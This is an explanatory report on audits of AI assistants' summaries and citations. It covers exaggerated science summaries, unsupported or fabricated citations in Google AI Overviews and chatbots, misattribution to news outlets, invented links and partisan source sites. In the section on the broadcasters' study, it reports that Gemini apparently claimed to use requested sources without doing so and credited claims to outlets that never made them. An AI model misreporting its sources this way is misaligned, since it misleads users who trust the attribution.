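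When a summary drops a hedge, trusting the source more can move a reader's belief further from the source's. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient has "possible pneumonia", meaning a chance of about 40%. A patient who trusts the doctor completely should also think it about 40% likely. If a summary leaves out "possible", the same trust will make her almost certain that she has pneumonia.

Summaries overstate much more often than they understate, so a user who can't check the source can reasonably assume that it is more cautious than the summary. This assumption is less reliable when the answer already expresses doubt, because assistants sometimes add doubt where the sources agree.

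### Whether people do any better

People also overstate research, and models may have learned to do it from them, as Chin-Yee suggests in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release about the 2025 study. Scientists can overstate results in their own abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to judge how strongly papers expressed their main results. In some fields, the result usually seemed stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section, although the study used one model and one publisher's journals. An assistant that reads only the abstract may therefore overstate a paper's findings even if it summarizes the abstract faithfully.

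Peters and Chin-Yee compared human and AI summaries of the same 100 medical articles. Experts had written the human summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, and GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced the AI summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts' summaries.

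The odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so it does not mean that nearly five times as many AI summaries contained a generalized conclusion. If 30% of the human summaries had contained one, the AI figure would be about 68%, a little over twice as high. The human summaries are also a high standard for comparison, because specialists writing for doctors have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office does.

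In a smaller comparison, *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* rated AI summaries of prostate cancer research 88.9% faithful and human ones 61.6%. But it used only ten AI summaries, written in scientific language, and compared them with plain-language summaries from a different collection. People who write for the public often add background that isn't in the paper. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that counting these deliberate additions as hallucinations is unfair to human writers, since models are more likely to make up what they add. The direct comparison on the same articles is better evidence, though it covers only older models.

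People can also misreport a source, as news coverage of the 2025 study shows. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". But the comparison with experts used only 600 AI summaries, none of them by Llama. An assistant could quote the article's sentence exactly, with a working link, and still misinform its reader about the study.

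## Audits of whether cited pages support the claims

Auditors collect answers from publicly available assistants, open the cited pages and check whether they support what the answers say. In most of the experiments on altered documents and on summaries, by contrast, researchers chose the texts that the models worked from. The audits do not test citation faithfulness.

### How an audit works

Anyone can check a single citation by opening the page. To check tens of thousands, researchers need programs, and they usually work in this order:

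1. They collect answers to a large set of questions, along with the pages the answers cite.
2. They split each answer into atomic claims, or at least into short passages.
3. A language model or a similar program compares each claim with the cited pages and decides whether they support it.
4. People check a sample of the program's decisions.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the splitting with an overview of the 2026 NFL draft, where American football teams choose new players. Their program turned the overview into 13 claims, one of which was that the first round would start at 8 pm on Thursday, April 23. Splitting keeps one wrong detail from making a long, otherwise correct sentence count as wrong. But the program can omit facts. For example, the overview listed ESPN among the channels showing the draft, but ESPN is missing from the 13 claims. In a sample of 100 overviews, people found errors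 in only 24 of the program's 1,379 claims, but they also found 273 facts that it had missed.

People did all of the checking in an early audit of four AI search engines, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. The figures differ partly because a sentence with no citation lowers the first but not the second. Those systems are long out of date, but anyone reading a newer audit still needs to check which of the two measures it uses.

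Failure rates are much higher when audits count whole answers instead of individual statements. The often-repeated figure that 50% to 90% of AI responses are not fully supported comes from a medical study by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. A response fails this test if any of its statements lacks support. If an assistant writes ten statements per answer, each with an independent 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of its answers will be fully supported (0.9¹⁰). About 65% of answers then fail, although only 10% of statements do. Xu and colleagues repeat the 50–90% figure as a rate for statements, which makes their own result look like a bigger improvement than it is.

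### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues collected the searches trending in the United States each day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, in 19 categories. They ran 55,393 searches, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches could not influence the results. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. Searches phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches.

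Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited, producing verdicts on 98,020 claims.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same statement |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 pm. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
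| Pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. | A flight around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

The last three verdicts together make up the 11.0% of claims counted as unsupported. Claims that no cited page mentioned were 2.6 times as common as claims that a page contradicted. This is mildly reassuring, because a claim missing from the page may still be true, whereas a contradiction means either the overview or the page is wrong. "Loosely supported" claims count as successes, which is generous for the Oscars claim, since the overview seems to have given last year's finishing time as this year's.

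Unsupported claims were spread unevenly across the overviews. Every claim had support in 41.9% of them, and fewer than half the claims did in 2.7%. If Xu and colleagues had counted whole answers, as the medical study did, they would have reported that 58.1% of overviews were not fully supported.

The 11.0% may be too high. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, so a claim supported only by a YouTube video would have counted as unsupported. About 60% of the claims marked "contradicted" or "not mentioned" came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also a problem, because Google takes them from live data and the cited weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers collected them. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category,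 which consists largely of weather searches, appeared to be supported.

The judge's mistakes, by contrast, make the share of unsupported claims look too low. Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two. Both were among the 40 verdicts of "supported", and in both Grok had overstated the support. If the same rate, one in 20, held for all supported claims, the total share of unsupported claims would rise to about 15%, though two mistakes are too few for a firm estimate.

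A user who has checked an overview can't assume that the next will be the same. When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the two overviews cited the same set of pages in only 0.24% of cases.

### Health questions

Agnoli and colleagues took their 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. For each conversation, doctors wrote what a good answer should include and avoid. The researchers sent the questions to Google on September 16–18, 2026, and Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

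They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, for a total of 24,060. About half (50.6%) had citations that could be checked. Another 20.8% were factual but had no citation, and 17.8% were headings or conversational remarks. The remaining 10.9% were undecided because at least one cited page was unreadable and the readable ones did not support the statement.

HallOumi, a program built to compare AI-written text with its sources, found support for 47.1% of the checkable statements. When people judged 100 statements themselves, they found that the program was too strict. It recognized 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76.1%) and 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (90.9%). Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct the result. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, the program should report:

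0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*) = 0.471

The first term is the supported statements that the program correctly accepts, and the second is the unsupported statements that it wrongly accepts. Solving for *p* gives 56.7%. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 45.3% and 68.6%.

The 56.7% also leaves out factual statements without citations. With them included, only about 40% of factual statements came with a page that supported them. Overviews with no citations were more common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). Much of that difference seems to come from question length, since the figures for short questions were 7.5% and 4.3%.

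The researchers then had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even the accuracy points were lost mostly because of missing content, not false statements. But for 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

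Well-supported overviews were no better as medical answers. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations 39.2%. A weak relation could have gone undetected, because HallOumi's verdicts differed from people's on 19 of the 100 statements, and such errors make a relation harder to see. Overviews also lose points for omissions under the doctors' criteria, and an overview can leave out an essential warning even if every sentence in it matches its source. Among the shorter questions there was a slight positive correlation of 0.06, which is far too small to help a user.

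### Why the two audits disagree

In audits of Google's overviews less than six months apart, Xu and colleagues found 11.0% of claims unsupported, and Agnoli and colleagues found 43.3% of cited statements unsupported. Google may have changed the overviews between the audits, but the audits also differed in almost every part of their methods.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
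| Questions | Trending searches, many about sport | Health questions averaging 44 words |
| What they checked | Single factual claims, without advice | Paragraphs and bullet points, including advice |
| Where they looked for support | Every page the overview cited | Only the pages attached to the statement |
| Judge's errors | Slightly generous | Strict, then corrected |
| Unreadable pages | Claim could count as unsupported | Statement set aside unless another page supported it |

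Xu and colleagues' audit would not have counted the instruction to keep a child awake, because they told their program to collect only facts that could be true or false and to leave out advice and instructions. That rule is reasonable for sports results, but advice is a large part of what people want from a health overview. Health had the highest support of any category in their audit, at 94.8%, but comparing this figure with Agnoli and colleagues' 56.7% would be a mistake, since it covers only the factual claims in a few dozen health overviews.

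Audit results also depend on whether a claim is checked against every page the overview cites or only the page linked beside it. Suppose an overview correctly gives the time a play ends and the time of the last bus, but attaches the theatre's link to the bus time and the bus company's link to the play. Both claims would count as supported under Xu and colleagues' method, because the overview cites both pages somewhere, but neither would under Agnoli and colleagues' method. The stricter rule better reflects the experience of a user who checks only the link beside a sentence, while the looser rule suits someone willing to open every cited page, which meant eight pages for a typical overview in Xu and colleagues' sample.

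The methods could disagree even when the links are in the right places. An overview might say in one sentence that the play ends at 10:15 pm and the last bus leaves at 10:40 pm, citing a different page for each fact. If the sentence is split into two claims, each is supported by one of the pages. HallOumi checks the whole sentence and looks for a single passage that supports all of it. Neither page has one, so the sentence would probably fail. Agnoli and colleagues accepted a paragraph if at least half of its factual sentences passed, which let some unsupported sentences through.

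The judges' errors explain some of the gap between the two results. The unsupported rate in the health audit was 52.9% before the correction for HallOumi's strictness, so the correction has already removed about ten percentage points from the difference. Unreadable pages can't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues treated them in a way that raised the unsupported rate, while Agnoli and colleagues set most of the doubtful cases aside, so treating such pages alike would probably have widened the gap.

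Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder. Their data support this only modestly, because the share of statements HallOumi judged supported, before correction, fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex. It was 49.9% for questions of 44 words or fewer, but even a short health question is unlike a search for the date of the NFL draft. Agnoli and colleagues also mention an audit, featured in *The New York Times* in April 2026, in which Oumi, the company that developed HallOumi, used the program and found support for 67% of statements. If Oumi divided up the text and matched the pages in the same way, the choice of questions could account for nearly half of the uncorrected gap between 47.1% and 89.0%, and differences in method for much of the rest.

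Neither result therefore applies to all AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues' figure is the better guide for someone looking up a date or a cast list. A parent wondering whether the page linked beside a medical instruction contains that instruction should expect a rate closer to Agnoli and colleagues' figure.

### The quality of the cited pages

The two audits also seem to contradict each other about which pages overviews cite. Xu and colleagues rated websites from 0 to 1 on a scale that combines several sets of credibility ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the other results on the first page. Of the cited links, 14.2% led to social media, video sites and similar sites where users post unvetted material, compared with 41.4% of the first-page links.

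Agnoli and colleagues found that ordinary results were slightly better than the pages cited in overviews. They scored each page on six criteria for health websites, including whether it names a qualified author or comes from a recognized institution, discloses funding and gives a date. The pages in overviews did worse on four criteria and about the same on the other two, and no gap exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation. The mix of sources also differed slightly. Cleveland Clinic, an American academic hospital, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations. WebMD, a commercial health site, supplied 1.4% of the ordinary results and 2.0% of the citations.

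Most of the contradiction disappears once the comparison is the same. Xu and colleagues compared overviews with the whole first page, including its many social media posts and videos, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used the top five results and excluded videos. When Xu and colleagues used just the top one, three or five results, overviews scored slightly lower than those results. So overviews seem to avoid the weaker material further down the page without improving on the results at the top. The lead Xu and colleagues found for overviews over the whole page also depends on the rating scale. It nearly vanished when they kept only the sites that two alternative scales covered, and on one of those scales the ordinary results scored very slightly higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

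Claims that cited better sources were not much more likely to be supported by them, and Xu and colleagues describe source quality and support as largely independent. A citation to a famous hospital is therefore weak evidence that the hospital's page supports the claim.

### What goes wrong with a citation

The largest of these audits, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), covers assistants other than AI Overviews. The researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, where people ask specialists about subjects such as law, cooking and car repair. They collected the answers in March and April 2026 and had GPT-4o mini check 761,495 citations against the cited pages. On a sample of 200, weighted towards the rarer failures, GPT-4o mini's verdict matched the human majority's 90.5% of the time.

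| Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim. | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes a weaker or narrower claim. | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite. | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related material, but about another context. | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page. | 24.5% |

As in Xu and colleagues' audit, cited pages were far more likely to leave a claim unaddressed than to contradict it. The paper's headline failure rate of 30.6% includes only the last two labels. Oddly, it leaves out citations to pages that contradict the claim, apparently because a reader who opens such a page can at least find the subject there. Counting every label other than "supported" as a failure would raise the rate to 38.8%.

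The label "fabricated" is misleading because the claim may still be true. One answer about YOLO, an image-recognition system, correctly described the system's design but cited a tutorial that did not contain the details. They came originally from the research paper that introduced YOLO.

In another case, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and called death alone a "trivially narrow" standard for a significant illness. It cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Seo and colleagues searched the page for "99.4%", found nothing and labelled the citation fabricated. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which means about 99.4% of those infected survived. The page doesn't support GPT-5's opinion about the standard, but the percentage is a correct inference that a user could confirm with a calculator,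 and an audit that only checks for matching words will label some inferences like this as fabricated.

Seo and colleagues also judged whether each cited page was a suitable kind of source for its subject. OpenAI's models had the lowest share of unsuitable sources, 11.7%, but 43.8% of their citations failed the test of whether the page supported the claim. For Anthropic's models, 12.9% of citations failed that test, but sources were unsuitable in 31.3% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, accurately repeated a fitness app's blog when asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood.

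This comparison between companies is less reliable than the overall figures because the researchers could not extract the text the same way for each. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, so a citation meant to support only the second sentence could fail because of the first. For Anthropic, they used a passage that the company's system returns with each citation. In the example about giving blood, that passage matches the blog almost word for word. If it is an extract from the page rather than the assistant's own sentence, the audit was partly comparing pages with themselves, and Anthropic's low failure rate is little evidence that its citations support its claims.

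A comparison within one company avoids that problem. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, which works through a problem before answering, failed on 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary Sonar model. Sonar Reasoning Pro also gave far fewer citations per answer. But reasoning made almost no difference to xAI's Grok, so a user can't assume that turning on reasoning will improve the citations.

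The researchers could read the pages for only 63.2% of the citations they collected. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because forums and blogs, which are often unsuitable sources, were the hardest pages to retrieve. This reasoning supports a lower bound for the rate of unsuitable sources, but it doesn't show that the unread pages were less likely to contain the claims. The true rate of unsupported citations could therefore be higher or lower than 30.6%.

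When the researchers asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, all ten models concluded that standard supplements contain very little. But the share of citations that failed ranged from none to all, depending on the model. A reader would have had no reason to prefer one answer to another without opening the links.

### How often people get citations wrong

Researchers have been checking citations in medical journals since the 1980s. They call any claim with a reference attached a "quotation", even if it contains no quoted words, and count it as wrong if the source doesn't support it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong, a rate that has not improved in four decades.

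About half of the errors were major, and Baethge and Jergas put the rate of major errors at 8.0%. One early study found articles that said people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. An AI assistant makes a very similar error when it cites a page that does not contain the claim. Minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients, were about as common as major ones.

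The human figure also depends on how researchers count. An earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), estimated the total error rate at 25.4%. Many of the underlying studies had divided errors by the number of references, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. If an article cites 100 references 156 times and gets 25 of those citations wrong, the error rate is 16%, not 25%. Applying the newer method to the same 28 studies lowered the estimate to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) made a similar correction and got 14.5%.

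Whether Google's overviews cite more reliably than these authors depends on the audit. Xu and colleagues' 11.0% is lower than the human rate, but it comes mostly from simple facts about sport and entertainment, and a claim could be supported by any page cited in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues' audit is a closer match because it also concerns medicine and checks the particular page attached to each statement. Even at the low end of its range, 31.4% of cited statements are unsupported, well above the 20.0% at the top of the plausible range for journal authors. On health questions, overviews probably cite less reliably than doctors and researchers writing for one another.

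Many of the journal studies also counted it as an error to cite a review article for a result that the review took from another paper, partly because a reader who follows the reference doesn't find the original evidence. These errors made up 5.3% of quotations in the studies that measured them. None of the AI audits applied such a rule, so an overview that reported a drug trial and linked to a health website's summary of it would pass if the summary contained the claim.

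## Audits of misattribution and the choice of sources

Journalists and their organisations have run many of the audits of misattribution, because they can tell more easily than most readers whether their publication ever made a claim that an AI answer attributes to it. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, has run several audits of the sources that assistants choose. Both groups know the subject well, but they also stand to gain if the public decides that AI answers need better sources.

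### Matching an excerpt to its article

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study of attribution by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers copied excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers, gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 questions. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results, so the articles were not hard to find.

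ChatGPT Search answered all 200 of its questions, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, 37%. The tools were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer, and paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The paid versions may still have been right more often, because attempting more questions can produce more right answers as well as more wrong ones, but paying for a tool did not make its confident answers safe to accept.

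Some tools invented links or cited copies of articles on other sites. Readers can still find the text in a copy, so citing one mostly hurts the original publisher, which loses the credit and the visit. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations.

The 57% figure comes from asking ChatGPT who published a given paragraph. People seldom do this, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT credits the wrong publisher in everyday answers. The Next Web wrote in 2026 that the figures "have not improved", but it relied on newer studies that tested other tasks.

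### Broadcasters check what assistants credit to them

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers.

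The auditors found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini's answers raised both averages substantially.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Excluding Gemini, about 18% of answers had a significant sourcing issue. That category is also wider than misattribution because it includes answers with no sources, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page.

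Gemini did often misattribute information, though. In 54% of its answers, it credited information to a broadcaster with a phrase such as "according to" but gave no link or linked to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. When Canada's CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini wrote that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of climate change. None of its five links led to CBC, and CBC's journalists could trace the statements only to interviews with experts.

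The wording of the questions may have caused some of this. The broadcasters began each one with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini claimed to use the requested sources without doing so. Someone who asks about the fires gives no such instruction, so the 54% is probably higher than the rate ordinary users saw. But many broadcasters that normally block assistants from reading their sites lifted the blocks for the test, which should have made correct citation easier.

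In other cases, assistants attributed claims to people or broadcasters who had not made them. Gemini listed Sweden's SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported the criticism. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a minister's description of a minerals deal, which the cited article had attributed correctly. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

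Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. For example, a union leader told the BBC that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", which keeps the meaning but attributes words to her that she didn't use.

The BBC had run a smaller version of the study on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The real improvement may have been larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. But the second round contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, and that would make the improvement look larger than it was.

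In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a 2026 round. It was still quoting the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figures are therefore a poor guide to current assistants, especially Gemini, whose free version ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time of the study.

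### Links to pages that never existed

Several assistants in the broadcasters' study linked to pages that did not exist, some of them apparently on the broadcasters' own websites. Norway's NRK worried that readers who followed such a link would think it had quietly removed an article.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how common these links are. They used a program to test about 23,000 links from answers that ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had given to research questions. If a page didn't load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, they counted the link as invented.

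By this definition, the models invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links were dead, counting both invented links and links to pages that had gone offline. Rao and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues' medical study had concluded that models with search avoid inventing links, but all ten of these models could search.

Two of the ten models were research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Rao and colleagues report that the agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other eight models. The agents' average is misleading because nearly three-quarters of their links came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. Research agents may therefore be no worse than other assistants.

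Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the true rates could also be lower, because the archive lacks many real pages and any of those that later went offline would count as invented.

A larger test covered 168,021 links that three newer models gave in response to questions written by experts in 32 fields. About 8.2% of the links were dead, from all causes. The subject could matter as much as the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. A long list of links was not a sign of reliability. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but GPT-5.1's share of dead links was twice as high.

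The researchers also gave the three models a small program, urlhealth, that tries a link and looks it up in the archive, and let the models replace links that failed. On 435 of the questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. These figures leave out the 10–20% of links that the program couldn't classify, often because a site blocks automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of those in a real browser, 11% were dead. Including them would add roughly one or two percentage points to each result, but the improvement would still be large. The weaker GPT-5-nano ran the check but kept proposing links that had failed it.

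The program checks only that a page exists, but in Seo and colleagues' audit about a quarter of citations led to a readable page that did not contain the claim. If a model replaces a dead link after writing its sentence, the new page may have played no part in the answer.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

An assistant can credit a claim to the right publisher and still mislead the reader about who that publisher is. In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how seven chatbots answered questions about the US midterm elections. They built the test around twelve websites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer disclosed that a site it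 cited was partisan.

In Alaska's Senate race, the *Juneau Independent* reported that American Independent Media is behind *The Alaska Independent*, which registered its website in May 2026, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent* has no connection with *The Alaska Independent*, despite their similar names. A voter who sees the explicit attribution "according to The Alaska Independent" learns the source's name but not who is behind it, which is what she most needs to know.

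ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so smaller differences mean little. Copilot's 54.2% and Claude's 50%, for example, differ by one answer. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. But NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so the chatbots may have found more of their articles.

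The audit measured which sites the answers cited, not whether the answers were true. Most answers presumably had other sources, since only 7.7% of them named a partisan site and no other site in their text. Even so, other news organisations found similar behaviour. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin that were targeting important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

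*The Washington Post* tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%, according to Werdmuller's (2026) account of the tests in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. Claude at first used established nonprofit voter guides, but by the second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too.

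Publishers' decisions also affect which sources an assistant can choose. Many public broadcasters block assistants, while someone who builds a site to influence them has good reason to let them in. *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, from the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew on all three outlets more than on the BBC. Blocking may help explain this difference.

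### Pages written by AI

Assistants also cite AI-written sources other than the Ballot Brief. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited four AI search engines and found that about 16% of the sources the engines cited were AI-generated, and that all four engines cited some. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that being cited doesn't make a source good.

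An AI-written page can be accurate, and a person may have checked it before publication. But the page may also just repeat other sources, with no author who established the claim. Locke's distrust of "quotations of quotations" applies to an assistant that summarizes another AI system's summary. The reader is unlikely to notice, because she sees one link and takes it for the origin of the claim.

Zhen and colleagues put 614 questions to four Chinese assistants, each through both its website and its phone app. Only about half of the sites cited in one version were also cited in the other. An audit of an assistant's web version may therefore reveal rather little about the sources that app users see.

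### Chatbots against search engines on foreign propaganda

The election audits show assistants citing questionable sites, but not whether a search engine would have served voters better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) compares chatbots with search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In July, the researchers put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

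The chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six corrected the one about the monastery. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often.

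The comparison favored the search engines, because they passed if any link on the first page was accurate, even one most people would never have opened. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive and the summaries' poor results a little less damning. Google's AI Overviews corrected the story in most cases. Bing's summaries mostly failed to, but they appeared for fewer than half of the questions.

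The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines listed them, but they sometimes told the user what kind of source they were citing, which seems to have helped them do better. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. NewsGuard found this sort of disclosure only once in 168 answers about the elections.

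The difference probably depends on how much other people had already written about the sources. Fact-checkers and reporters follow Russian state media closely, whereas few people had written about a website that opened in Alaska in May. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in a study not yet published, AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a later case that fits this explanation. On October 20, 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. The stories in NPR's test were mostly older, and NewsGuard had already prepared fact-checks of them. If this explanation is right, assistants are least dependable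 in the first days of a story and in places with few reporters.

One failure in NPR's test was also a misattribution. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video that impersonated it. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A reader who trusts *Le Point* would have been better off with no source than with this false attribution.

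### Interests and difficult questions

The broadcasters in the EBU study want more control over how AI companies use their work and more prominent links to it, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. Their journalists also judged answers that used their employers' names. This hardly matters for checking whether a link leads to CBC, since anyone can open it. It could matter more for judging whether an answer gave enough context or whether an issue was "significant". The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the broadcasters, and the EBU and BBC acknowledge that journalists may have applied the scale differently.

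NewsGuard's analysts wrote the election audit themselves, and *Politico* did not repeat the test. NewsGuard would probably sell more ratings if people worried more about chatbots' sources. The propaganda test deserves extra weight because its result went against that interest. Although NPR had taken part in the EBU study, it and NewsGuard together reported that chatbots did better than search engines.

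The choice of questions probably affects the results more than any of these interests. NewsGuard usually starts from a false story it already knows about and asks about it as, say, a voter or a worried parent would. Lawfare describes this method as red-teaming, or deliberately looking for failures. It is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong. If a chatbot failed on a quarter of questions about planted stories, and one in every 200 questions people asked was about such a story, those failures would affect one answer in 800. Google made a similar objection to NPR's test, calling its questions "rare". The EBU and BBC chose their questions without regard to difficulty, so their results are closer to everyday use, at least for news.

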